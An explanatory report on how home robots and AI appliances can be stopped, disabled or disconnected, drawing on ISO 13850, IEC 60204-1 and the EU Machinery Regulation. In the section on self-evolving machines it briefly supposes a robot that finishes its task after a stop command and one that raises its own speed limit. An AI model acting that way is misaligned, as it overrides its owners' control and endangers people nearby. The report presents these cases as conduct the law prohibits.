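# Stop and disable functions for users of consumer AI products

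## What do stop, disable and disconnect mean in a product that runs AI?

Many household products now run AI, including televisions, speakers, cars and vacuum cleaners. Humanoid robots joined them when the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot named NEO, which Jang, Sleeper and Børnich announced in *NEO Home Robot* (2025). Owners can stop these products, or switch off parts of them, with a button on the product, a spoken word, a setting in a phone app or the power plug. The choice matters more than it does on a kettle, where one switch turns everything off, because a product with AI usually consists of several systems, some in the house and some on a company's servers, and most of its controls act on only a few of them.

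In this report, stopping a product means bringing it to rest. Overriding an automatic function means taking control from it temporarily without switching it off, as when an owner steers a robot by remote control and its own navigation resumes afterwards. Disabling a function means switching it off while the product goes on working. Disconnecting a product means cutting its link to the network, and so to every service that runs elsewhere.

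Stops differ by purpose. A normal stop is the ordinary control for bringing a machine safely to rest at the end of use. An emergency stop is meant to end or avert danger. According to ISO's international standard for emergency stops, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), a single human action starts it, and it overrides everything else the machine is doing. In a protective stop, the machine halts itself without human action, for example when a sensor detects a hand in the way.

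### The layers of a home robot

A household robot might walk around a flat, carry laundry and clear the table. Motors move its joints, and brakes can hold them. A computer in its body, the local controller, calculates many times a second how to move each joint and keep the robot upright. Cameras and microphones send the controller information about the room, and can also send pictures and sound to anyone with remote access.

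The remaining layers are outside the robot. A remote model, which is an AI model on the maker's or a supplier's servers, turns a command such as "clear the table" into steps and sends them to the robot. When the model can't manage a task, one of the maker's employees can control the robot from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. The owner gives orders and checks on the robot through a phone app tied to an account. An update server delivers new software, which may change what any of the other layers can do.

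Each of these layers already exists in some product, though makers divide the work differently. Amazon's Astro, a wheeled home robot with a screen, handles its navigation data on the device, but Amazon processes the owner's spoken requests and stores the map of the home in its cloud. 1X's robot NEO has a language model on board. For chores it cannot yet do, the product page, *NEO*, offers scheduled sessions in which a company "Expert" supervises the robot remotely. The owner can also pilot it from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. Jang and colleagues promise new abilities with every software update.

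### What each action ends

The table below shows how some common actions would affect the imaginary robot, which runs on a battery. The last column lists what has to be working for each action to succeed. The actions differ in these requirements as much as in their effects.

| Action | What it ends | What it leaves running | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the stop button on the body | Movement | Controller, cameras, microphones, network link, updates | The button and the circuit or software behind it |
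| Saying "stop" | The current movement | Every layer; the robot can take a new order at once | Microphones and speech recognition, plus the network if recognition is remote |
| Pausing in the app | The current task, until someone resumes it | Every layer, including the motors that keep the robot standing | Phone, account, the maker's servers and the robot's connection |
| Switching off one feature, such as the arms | That feature | Everything else | A setting on the robot or in the app |
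| Turning off the home Wi-Fi | Remote model, remote operator, updates and most app control | Motors, controller, sensors and buttons | The robot having no other connection |
| Unplugging the charger | Charging | Every layer, until the battery is empty | Nothing, but the effect comes hours late |
| Closing the account | App access and services tied to the account | Motors, controller and buttons; perhaps stored recordings | The maker's procedures and terms |
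| Switching the robot off | Every layer inside the robot | Account, servers and stored data | A power control that responds |

A stop button generally does less than people expect. The PR2, a research robot from around 2010, has a red "run stop" that disables only the motors. ROS's *PR2 run stops*, a tutorial from the project behind the robot's software, explains that programs, sensors and the counters that track each joint keep running. The designers chose this to make recovery easy, so that people would press the button without hesitation. On the newer Stretch 4, also a research machine, tapping the button on the head blocks the motion controller in the firmware, the low-level software that drives the hardware. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* warns that this button is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and comes with no safety guarantee.

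Voice and app commands pass through more equipment before they reach the motors. Amazon lists "Astro, stop" among the ways to halt its robot. It says that voice requests in general go to the cloud once the device detects the wake word, so a spoken stop may need a working connection, and it certainly needs working microphones. Roborock, a Chinese maker of robot vacuum cleaners, says in *Can the robot vacuum work without Wi-Fi?* that its machines respond to basic voice commands offline. App control is even more vulnerable to a lost connection. Smartmi, another maker of cleaning robots, tells owners that if the network fails during a cleaning run, the robot keeps cleaning and the app can no longer control it. The buttons on the robot still work.

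Disabling a feature is narrower than any of this, and sometimes narrower than its label suggests. Roborock's Saros Z70 is a vacuum cleaner with a small arm that picks up socks and slippers. Roborock's *Is the robotic arm safe?* explains that an owner can disable the arm. It then no longer extends by itself, but the vacuum still cleans. The microphone button on an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, is less obvious because it disables the device's microphones but not the assistant. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off* confirms that the speaker then ignores spoken commands in the room, but the owner can still control it from the phone app and give it voice commands through the app or a voice remote.

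Turning off the Wi-Fi disconnects a robot only if it has no other connection. NEO also has Bluetooth and 5G, the mobile-phone network, so switching off the home router may not take it offline. Disconnecting can also take time. According to Roborock's *Robotic Vacuum Cleaner User Manual*, the owner of a Saros Z70 deactivates Wi-Fi on the robot itself by pressing the Reset button until a voice message plays and then waiting five minutes.

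The plug is perhaps the most misleading control, because pulling it always worked on older appliances. NEO has an 842 watt-hour battery, which 1X rates at four hours of running, so the robot can keep running for hours after its charger is unplugged. The owner of a Saros Z70 cannot switch it off while it is charging and must take it off the dock first.

Closing the account changes records and permissions but sends no command to the imaginary robot's motors. Whether the robot remains useful afterwards depends on how much its maker has tied to the account. Astro's owner can take the milder step of unpairing a phone in the robot's settings, which ends that phone's access to the live video. Amazon provides separate controls for deleting maps and recordings in the cloud.

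### Still and recording, offline and moving

A person in the room cannot judge a robot's state from its movement. In its monitoring modes, Home and Away, Amazon's Astro stands in one place unless it has a paid subscription and the patrol feature. It can still detect an unfamiliar person and alert the owner, who can then open a live view from a phone. Someone standing beside the robot can normally cancel a live view as it starts, but Amazon removes that option in Away mode and while Astro is investigating an event. A green light on top of the robot shows that it is streaming.

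The opposite case, a disconnected product that still runs, is just as common. A Roborock vacuum without Wi-Fi will clean the whole home and return to its dock at the push of a button. No remote model is involved and nobody can watch through the network, but the brushes and wheels still move and a person can still trip over the machine. Disconnecting the vacuum greatly improves privacy but doesn't make it any safer for a toddler on the floor.

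Makers can design one control that both stops a robot from moving and turns off its sensors. Pressing Astro's microphones and cameras button once cuts power to the microphones, the cameras, and the navigation and depth sensors. Astro cannot move without those sensors, according to Amazon's instructions for the button. The robot stays switched on, however. To power it down, the owner has to hold the same button until a menu appears and then choose Power Off on the screen, according to Amazon's help page on turning Astro off.

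Cutting power is not always the safest way to stop a product. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a stopped product poses no unacceptable danger, and a legged robot may need power to stay in that state. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, written for a legged robot, warns that the robot may sink to the floor after an emergency stop and advises against using the button for everyday stopping.

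### Law, standards and the harmonised standard

Rules about stopping also come in layers, from general to specific. The most general layer is law. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies to machinery until *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The law sets "essential health and safety requirements", which state what a machine must achieve but leave much of the engineering open. One of them requires a means of isolating a machine from all its energy sources. For a machine with a plug, unplugging it is enough if the operator can see that it stays unplugged. This works well for a bench saw, but a robot with a charged battery has a second energy source, which unplugging does not isolate.

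Below the law are technical standards, which expert committees write. ISO sorts machinery standards by breadth:

- Type A standards give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. Suva's *The universe of European standards for machine safety*, a guide from the Swiss accident insurer, gives EN ISO 12100 as its example, which deals with assessing and reducing risk.
- Type B standards treat one subject across many machines. Type B1 covers aspects of safety such as noise or safe distances, and type B2 covers safeguards such as guards and two-hand controls. The emergency stop standard is type B2.
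- Type C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine, or a group of similar ones.

ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the same structure as the international framework for machine safety standards. Where a type C standard, which covers one particular kind of product, differs from the general standards, the type C standard takes precedence. It can therefore override a general rule on emergency stops.

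A button labelled "Emergency Stop" does not necessarily follow ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with an arm, has a button with that label, but its declaration of conformity does not list ISO 13850. The declaration cites the Machinery Directive, EN ISO 12100, and the household-appliance standards EN 60335-1 and EN IEC 60335-2-2, the latter for vacuum cleaners. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop holds until a person resets it. On the Saros Z70, if nobody resets the arm within ten minutes, the arm resets itself and the robot goes to sleep. This is not evidence of a breach, since a maker need not follow every standard that might apply.

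Standards are voluntary in principle, but harmonisation gives some of them legal weight in Europe. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in support of a law. The Commission checks their drafts against the law's requirements and, if a standard passes, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, according to the Commission's request for standards under the new Regulation, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the law. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a limit the Commission also stated under the older Directive, and an authority can still show that a particular product is unsafe.

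Following harmonised standards can spare a manufacturer an outside assessment. The Regulation lists certain higher-risk categories of machinery. For one part of that list, the maker may assess its own product only if it has followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor. For machinery not on the list, the maker assesses the product itself whether or not it has followed the standards.

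The presumption also has a start date and sometimes an end date. In the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024), EN ISO 12100 has carried the presumption since April 2011 with no end date, while EN 1037, an older standard on preventing unexpected start-up, lost it in September 2020. In *Why Does Presumption of Conformity Matter* (2026), the product-testing company Intertek reports that manufacturers are asking more questions about these listings as the new Regulation approaches. CEN and CENELEC had to submit their first drafts of standards for the Regulation by 20 January 2026. Intertek (2026) noted that February that a draft confers no presumption until the Commission has confirmed it and published the reference.

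### Danger and the owner's say

People want these controls for two reasons. The first is physical danger. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, and 1X gives its top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, so it matters that a stop works every time. ISO uses the term safety function for a function whose failure can immediately increase risk, and makers have to show that such a function is reliable. The second reason is that owners want a say over functions they did not want, such as an assistant that listens, a camera that uploads or a feature that arrived with an update. The owner of a smart speaker may want the microphone off even though the speaker is unlikely to injure anyone.

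Machinery law deals mainly with danger. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances and, according to its recitals (introductory notes on its purpose), does not address risks specific to a product's Wi-Fi function. An owner who objects to a feature must usually rely on other laws or whatever settings the maker provides. Preventing danger can also conflict with letting owners disable features, because the cameras an owner wants to switch off may also keep a robot from walking into someone. Amazon's Astro cannot move while its cameras are off, which protects safety and privacy but leaves the owner without a working robot.

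## What must an emergency stop do, and how is it built?

Emergency stops come from factories, where engineers have settled most of the design questions in two standards. ISO 13850 specifies what the stop must do, whatever energy powers the machine. Its 2015 edition is still current, though ISO began a periodic review in October 2025. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60204-1 (2016), *Electrical equipment of machines*, covers the electrical requirements. EU law separately requires emergency stops on many machines.

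### What the button must do

ISO includes emergencies that arise from a person's behaviour while the machine is operating normally, so a child who crawls under a robot's arm as it clears a table can cause one. Because a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, a stop command does not qualify if the user has to unlock a phone first or confirm the command on an "Are you sure?" screen.

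An emergency stop must override all other functions at all times and in every operating mode, except that it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. If a home robot had separate modes for cleaning, remote operation by the maker's staff and installing updates, its stop button would have to work in all three. A stop that exists only in software would fail this requirement during an update, because it is unavailable while that software restarts.

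By default, each button stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only part of the machine if stopping all of it would create new dangers or disrupt production unnecessarily. A person standing at such a button must be able to tell what it stops, preferably from its position or a pictogram and without reading instructions.

Until a person deliberately resets the stop, no start command may affect the stopped operations. For an AI product, this must include commands from an app, a voice assistant or a remote model. The reset must not start the machine, only permit a restart, which takes a separate action. Otherwise, releasing the button could start the machine while someone else still had a hand in the mechanism. IEC 60204-1 adds that the reset must happen at the device where the stop began. If people have pressed several buttons, the machine stays still until someone has reset them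 all.

SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* explains how to stop and restart a cleaning robot. The user presses the emergency button, and the machine halts with its power still on. After checking that the robot and its surroundings are safe, the user twists the button to the right until it springs up. Cleaning resumes only when the user presses a different button, which is also used for ordinary pauses. *ISO13850*, a guide from the industrial switch maker IDEC, quotes a related requirement that manufacturers instruct users to inspect the machine for the cause of the emergency before releasing the button.

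Many household products have a single button that starts the machine on one press and stops it on the next. A frightened person may press it twice and restart the machine. IEC 60204-1 permits such a control only for functions that cannot lead to a hazardous situation.

An emergency stop may supplement other safeguards but not replace them. *E-Stop*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Leuze, ranks it below safer construction and technical protection because it works only if a person acts. The maker of a home robot should therefore limit its speed and grip, and add sensors that trigger a protective stop, before relying on anyone to reach a button. ISO also cautions that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so someone cutting hair out of a robot's wheels should first switch the robot off completely, even if the emergency stop is already pressed.

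### Pressing without weighing the consequences

Clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires the maker to design the emergency stop so that nobody has to consider the effects before deciding to press it.

The rules for the button's appearance have the same purpose. The button must be red, with a yellow background where practicable, and neither should carry text or symbols. According to IDEC, people may hesitate over words they cannot read, and even those who can read them probably react faster to the colours alone. Arrows that show how to release the button should be inconspicuous, since someone might think they show how to operate it. The "Emergency Stop" label on Roborock's Saros Z70 goes against the advice to avoid text.

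Clause 4.1.1.6 is fairly easy to satisfy on a conveyor belt, which is safe at rest in almost any position. For a home robot with AI, it is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the effect of stopping depends on what the robot is doing. An arm holding a pan of hot soup may drop it if the motors lose power. Locking the arm in place would prevent that, but it would also keep a child's hand pinned if the arm had pressed it against the table. A robot helping someone out of a chair presents another problem, because the person may be leaning on it.

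The other requirements concern the button and its circuit, so an engineer can check them on a workbench. Clause 4.1.1.6 covers every situation in which someone might press the button. The maker of a single-purpose machine can list those situations, but a robot that plans its own movements from spoken requests can encounter more than its maker can list, and each update that adds a skill adds more.

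The ISO standard allows a gentler stop than freezing on the spot. It requires dangerous movement to end "in an appropriate manner", without creating new hazards or needing further help from the user. The maker may choose how sharply the machine slows and in what order its parts shut down. The stop may also include a movement, such as reversing, so a gripper could halt and then slowly open.

A stop sequence that adapts to the situation needs a working computer and accurate perception, and a fault in either may have caused the emergency. A robot that has mistaken a hand for a cup is unlikely to work out how to let go of it. Makers can avoid much of this problem by restricting what the robot can do beforehand. If it never lifts hot liquids and never grips hard enough to injure, simply stopping is acceptable in far more situations.

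The designers of the PR2 research robot recognised that inconvenience also makes people hesitate to use an emergency stop. An owner who expects a long restart or a lost map has a reason not to use it, even though stopping would hurt nobody.

### From the button to the motors

ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output. In a typical electrical design, the signal passes through four stages:

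1. A person hits the button, and a mechanical latch holds it down after the hand has gone. The button has a standard of its own, IEC 60947-5-5, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 60947-5-5:2016* (2024) describes as covering low-voltage stop devices with a mechanical latch.
2. The button's movement forces a pair of electrical contacts apart. Engineers call this direct or positive opening. Rigid parts transmit the force of the hand, so the contacts separate even if a spring has broken or they have stuck together.
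3. A safety relay, or a small controller built for safety functions, detects that the current has stopped and switches off its own outputs.
4. Those outputs either open heavy switches in the motors' supply or block the electronics that make the motors turn.

Current flows through the button's closed contacts while the machine runs, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current and stops the machine. IEC 60204-1 lists this principle, stopping by de-energising, among its measures for limiting the risk from failures. If the button instead sent a current when pressed, a cut wire would disable it and nobody would find out until they needed it.

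The AI model and the computer that runs it are not part of this chain. They may keep sending movement commands after someone presses the button, but the motors cannot carry them out. By contrast, the button on Hello Robot's Stretch 4 relies on firmware.

A machine can remove power from its motors without switching off completely. Under IEC 60204-1, it is enough to remove the power that produces torque or force, for example by electronic means. Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop, which safely ends dangerous movement, from "emergency off", which safely ends the flow of energy. Neither guarantees the other, because voltage can remain on a motor's electronics after an emergency stop, and a raised part without a brake can fall after the energy is cut. SoftBank Robotics lists smoke and fire among the reasons to press the emergency button on its cleaning robot, but pressing it leaves the power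 on. The button would stop a smoking robot from driving around, but users could not rely on it to end an electrical fault.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts that power at once. It then coasts or drops until friction, a brake or the floor halts it.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors first use their power to slow the machine in a controlled way. The machine cuts the power once it is at rest.
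- In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, and the maker uses a risk assessment to choose between them. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as a robot standing still until its owner resumes a task in the app. It is weaker in an emergency because the motors still have power, so a faulty command could move the machine again.

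The standard has an exception that may matter a lot for robots that fall over without power. If cutting the power would create additional risks, the maker may leave it on after a controlled stop. The machine must then monitor that it is standing still. If it is not, it must remove the power without creating a hazardous situation, which is difficult for a machine that needs power to stay upright.

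A Category 0 stop depends on very little because it only has to cut the power. A Category 1 stop is usually shorter and steadier, but something has to control the motors while they slow down. If the computer that caused the emergency is also the one controlling the motors, the controlled slowdown may never happen.

Motor manufacturers use a timer in case a controlled stop fails. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 0 to Safe Torque Off, a drive function that prevents the motor from producing any turning force. It matches category 1 to SS1-t, in which the drive slows the motor for a fixed time and then applies Safe Torque Off, even if the slowing has failed. A faulty robot could still move during that fraction of a second, so its maker has to include the delay when calculating how far the robot might travel.

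### How often the stop may fail

ISO sets a minimum reliability for the stop circuit. The clause, as quoted by IDEC, requires at least "performance level c" or SIL 1, the lowest grade on a parallel scale. Performance levels are defined in another standard, ISO 13849-1, and run from a, the least reliable, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that a safety function will fail dangerously in an hour of operation. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the stop unable to work, whether or not an accident follows.

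Certifico, a publisher of guidance on product safety, puts the chance of a dangerous failure at level c between one and three in a million per hour. The chance can be as low as one in ten million at level d and one in a hundred million at level e. At level c, a machine that ran day and night would have one such failure every 38 to 114 years on average. That is a low risk for a single owner, but a manufacturer with 100,000 robots, each used four hours a day, could expect about 150 to 440 stop functions to fail dangerously each year, over 146 million hours of use.

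Many of those failures would go unnoticed, because owners rarely press the button. If a robot is at the weaker end of level c and cannot test its own circuit, the chance that its stop has failed after a year of four hours of use a day is about one in 230. Pressing the button occasionally would reveal many such faults, and IEC 60204-1 lists functional tests, automatic or manual, among the ways to reduce risk.

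For level c, a single channel, meaning one path from the button to the motors, may be enough, according to Leuze. Higher levels generally need two channels, so that one can stop the machine if the other fails, and monitoring that detects the first fault. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how to build circuits for every level from a to e. Its running example is a paper-cutting guillotine, which reaches level e by using two different kinds of logic in parallel.

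A maker may need to exceed the minimum level. The usual chart for choosing a level considers how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. A strong robot that shares a room with a toddler is high-risk on all three counts. Since an emergency stop only supplements other safeguards, the maker should apply the highest levels first to the functions that protect the toddler without anyone having to act, such as limits on speed and force.

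A maker would struggle to show that a spoken "stop" command reaches level c. A speech recogniser can work as designed and still miss a shout over a running tap, and failure rates for relays and contacts don't measure that kind of miss.

### How far the robot travels

A reliable stop still takes time. The distance a machine covers between the moment danger appears and the moment it comes to rest is

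d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the total delay before it starts to slow, and a is its deceleration. The first term is the distance covered at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance. A machine slowing evenly from v to zero takes v / a seconds and moves at half its original speed on average, which gives v² / (2a).

A home robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, a slow walking pace, and braking at 2 metres per second squared has a braking distance of 0.64 / 4, or 0.16 metres. The delays before braking starts are illustrative assumptions. With a button on the robot, the delay is 1.1 seconds, made up of one second to notice the danger and press the button and 0.1 seconds for the circuit. With a locked phone, it is eight seconds: one to notice the danger, two to get the phone out, two to unlock it, two to open the app and find the control, and one to tap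 it and send the command over the network.

| How the stop begins | Delay | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the robot (protective stop) | 0.2 s | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 0.32 m |
| Button on the robot, within reach | 1.1 s | 0.88 m | 0.16 m | 1.04 m |
| Phone in the hand, app already open | 2.0 s | 1.60 m | 0.16 m | 1.76 m |
| Phone in a pocket, locked | 8.0 s | 6.40 m | 0.16 m | 6.56 m |

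If the stop command came from a locked phone, the robot would cross a five-metre room and hit the far wall before the command arrived. Doubling the deceleration would shorten the stopping distance by only 8 centimetres, whereas each second of delay adds 80. Even if someone pressed the button on the robot, it would travel more than a metre before stopping, which is too far to protect a person standing half a metre in front of it. This is a practical reason to rank emergency stops below automatic safeguards.

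The stop category affects the second term, the braking distance. If a category 0 stop left the same robot to coast, slowing at only 0.5 metres per second squared, its braking distance would grow from 0.16 to 0.64 metres. Speed matters more, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. At NEO's top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, a robot with the same brakes would travel more than 16 metres before stopping if someone pressed the button after 1.1 seconds. A robot has no good reason to run that fast in a living room, and a speed limit that the AI cannot lift would improve safety there more than a better button would.

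The table also applies only if the user is close enough to press the button. Factories place buttons at intervals so that one is always nearby. Leuze cites a European standard for packaging machines under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to reach one. On a mobile robot, the button moves with the machine. If the robot is moving away at 0.8 metres per second, a person who starts 3 metres behind it and walks at 1.4 metres per second needs five seconds to catch it, during which the robot travels 4 metres.

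### Wireless stop controls

A portable stop control would let a user stop a robot without having to catch it, and factories and construction sites already use such controls. IEC 60204-1 allows an emergency stop on a portable wireless control, but not as the machine's only emergency stop. ISO 13850, as quoted by IDEC, also requires at least one stop device to be permanently available on the machine. Under these standards, a phone app can therefore supplement a robot's stop button but cannot replace it.

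The main concern with wireless control is a lost connection. The system must check the link continuously or at suitable intervals, show whether the link is working, and warn the operator if a weak signal or low battery could break it. If the link is down for longer than a period set in the risk assessment, the machine must stop automatically, though it may first move to a predetermined state if stopping immediately would be dangerous. When the link returns, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it.

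Restoring power, reconnecting, or switching the remote control off and on again must not cancel an emergency stop that a person has pressed. The instructions must tell users to reset a stop from a portable wireless control only once they can see that the cause of the stop has gone. An owner who taps "resume" on a phone at work cannot see this, except perhaps through the robot's camera. The European edition of IEC 60204-1 therefore requires one or more additional fixed resets where the risk assessment shows that resetting from the portable control is inadequate.

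An inactive remote control can look exactly like a working one, so ISO 13850 requires makers to use at least one of three remedies, according to IDEC. The stop button can change colour by lighting up while it is active, a cover can hide it while it is inactive, or the maker can provide proper storage for controls not in use. A phone app could grey out its stop button when the connection fails, but it would first have to detect the failure.

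Security requirements can make a stop harder to use. Portable wireless controls must have a key switch, an access code or something similar to prevent unauthorised use. A phone's lock screen does this well, but it delays the owner and prevents everyone else in the room from using the stop. A sensible compromise would be to require the code for starting and steering the robot, but let anyone who picks up the device stop it. An intruder could then stop the robot, but this is usually less harmful than moving it.

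The IEC is revising IEC 62745, its separate standard for wireless controls. Voting on the draft second edition (2025), *Requirements for cableless control systems of machinery*, closed in February 2026, and the details may still change. The draft distinguishes an active stop, in which the remote control sends a stop signal, from a passive stop, which begins when the machine no longer receives a valid signal. Loss of range, a dead battery or radio interference would each cause a passive stop. The remote control must therefore keep transmitting even when the operator is doing nothing.

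After a lost connection, the receiver would ignore movement commands until it received a "neutral" message, in which no movement command is active. If an operator leaned on a joystick while changing the battery, the machine would stay still until the operator let go and pushed the joystick again.

The draft also demands more than the minimum for a wired button. Each safety function must reach performance level c with a Category 3 design, or SIL 1 with tolerance of one hardware fault, so a single fault should not disable the stop. (These design categories describe how a circuit copes with faults and have nothing to do with stop categories.) Corrupted messages have their own limit. The rate of errors that slip through undetected is

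Λ = R × ν × b

where R is the probability that one corrupted message passes the receiver's checks, ν is the number of safety messages per hour, and b is the number of receivers listening. The result must stay below 1 percent of the failure rate allowed for the function. At the upper limit of level c, that means 3 in 100 million per hour. A remote control that sends ten messages a second to one robot sends 36,000 an hour, so fewer than about one message in a trillion may pass with an undetected error. Engineers can achieve this with strong error-detecting codes, but an ordinary phone app comes with no evidence that it does.

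### Machines that need no emergency stop

ISO excludes two groups of machines from its standard, one of which is hand-held and hand-operated machines. Leuze gives hand-guided power tools as an example. The user is already holding such a tool and can usually stop it by releasing the trigger. This doesn't change when a hand-held product uses AI, as in a toothbrush that adjusts its own speed.

The other exclusion covers machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A television or smart speaker has no dangerous movement to stop, so adding one would not make it physically safer. A light robot vacuum is not exempt just because it seldom hurts anyone, since the exclusion depends on whether a stop would reduce the risk, however small that risk is. Its maker could still argue that stopping the vacuum makes no real difference to the risk.

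The same argument would be weak for a legged robot. The robot could fall on someone when it loses power, but IEC 60204-1 already allows a controlled stop that leaves the motors powered under monitoring. A stop that is dangerous in some positions may still prevent injury in many others, so the maker's task is to design a better stop.

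## Which household products must have a stop by law or standard?

In the European Union, whether a household product must have a stop depends mainly on whether it counts as machinery. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require makers of machinery to fit a stop control and usually an emergency stop. Other products fall under broader safety laws that have no rule about stop buttons, and their makers turn to technical standards for the details. A robot mower almost certainly counts as machinery, and a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi probably doesn't. The status of a home humanoid, which could do far more harm than a vacuum, is unsettled.

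### Stopping under the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III, the annex containing the Regulation's essential requirements, covers stopping. Every machine must have a normal stop. Once the dangerous functions have stopped, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). If the machine's work calls for it, the maker may also provide an operational stop, which leaves that energy on, but the machine must then monitor that it is standing still. An operational stop resembles a category 2 stop in the electrical standard. Stop controls must have priority over start controls, including start commands from an app or a remote model.

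The law's requirements for the emergency stop, including the exemption for hand-held machines, largely match those of ISO 13850. The law is more specific about when an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. If a small robot's ordinary button halts it within a tenth of a second, and a separate red button would stop it no faster, its maker has a good case for leaving out the red button. The maker of a humanoid that takes two seconds to lower its arms during a normal stop has a much weaker case, because a faster stop may be possible.

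Two general principles in Annex III relax these duties. A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet a requirement fully, the maker must come as close as possible. A company whose robot falls over whenever it loses power might rely on the second principle, but it would first have to show that a better stop is not yet technically possible.

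### Rules for machines that learn

The 2006 Machinery Directive had no specific rules on machines that change their own behaviour. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) covers the new Machinery Regulation's rules on these machines and counts robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour among the Regulation's central novelties.

The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker writes that definition, and the Regulation does not limit how broad it may be. An inspector can test whether a robot stays within its bounds if its task is folding laundry in one room, but the rule excludes almost nothing if the task is "household chores" and the space is "the home". A broader definition does mean more work for the maker, who must assess the risks of everything inside it, including hazards that could foreseeably arise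 as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

The Regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to maintain its inherent safety. Correcting is broader than stopping, and could include changing a setting, taking over by hand or installing new software. The Regulation does not reserve this power for the owner, so a maker could argue that its own staff can correct the machine remotely. That argument is weak for a robot that works offline, because the maker's staff cannot correct it remotely without a connection, and the requirement has no exception for lost connections.

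Some rules in the same section apply to every machine but matter more when a model decides what to do. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the stop command. A robot that continued to the kitchen to finish its task after receiving the command would break this rule. A machine also must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. For example, a robot that learned that its owner liked quick work could not raise its speed above the limit in the maker's risk assessment.

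Where relevant, the Regulation also requires a machine of this type to communicate what it will do and why, in a way its operators understand. This could improve safety more than a second button would, because a person who knows what the robot will do next needs less time to react.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a robot that goes on learning in its owner's home. It is less clear whether it fits a robot whose model was trained in advance and stays frozen between updates. The European Commission is preparing a guide that may help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group met on 5 November 2026 and approved four chapters, which cover cybersecurity, seats, vibration and overhead power lines. The notes on AI safety functions and on autonomous mobile machinery were still unfinished. The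 Commission's guide will not be legally binding, even when complete.

### Machines that move around

Part 3 of Annex III adds requirements for mobile machines and exempts their travelling function from section 1.2.4. The duty to fit an emergency stop therefore covers a mobile robot's arms, blades or grippers, but not its driving or walking. Under separate European Union rules for travel, the machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely under all the conditions its maker allows for. A driver must have a main device for stopping it and, where safety requires, an independent emergency device in case the main one fails.

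These rules assume that a machine has a driver, who may ride on it, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. An autonomous machine, which may have no driver, must instead work inside an enclosed and protected zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A home robot would need the detectors because fencing off a living room is impractical. The law thus relies mainly on protective stops for a robot's travel and adds the emergency stop for everything else the robot does. A sensible maker would still make the emergency stop button halt the legs or wheels, because a frightened person will not distinguish between travel and other movement.

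Part 3 also requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function" that sends information and warnings to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is inactive.

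These rules make sense for a driverless tractor or a warehouse truck but fit a home badly. Seeing the working area indirectly requires cameras, so an owner who wants to supervise a robot from the office has to accept live video of the flat. Read literally, the condition applies to stopping as well as starting. If the robot's camera was off and a child phoned to say it was behaving strangely, the owner would not be allowed to stop it remotely, which lawmakers surely did not intend. The words "where relevant" leave makers some room to argue that a home robot needs no such function, particularly if someone is always in the room with it.

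A 1X employee who takes over the robot during a chore does more than supervise it by starting, stopping and parking it, and so looks more like a driver using a remote control. The Regulation therefore requires the robot, like other remote-controlled machinery, to stop automatically when the driver loses control, when it receives a stop signal, when it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or when an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time.

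Part 3 also requires the maker to provide an easily accessible device for disconnecting a mobile machine's battery. Unplugging the charger doesn't stop a robot that runs on its battery, so a battery switch would be the closest equivalent to unplugging a kettle, though a standing robot might fall when it loses power.

### Which household products escape these rules

Article 2(2)(p) of the Regulation excludes some electrical products, including audio and video equipment, information technology equipment, and household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive, two other EU safety laws. Televisions and smart speakers are therefore excluded. The Regulation still covers electrically operated furniture, such as a bed that raises its headrest when it detects snoring. A separate exclusion applies to cars.

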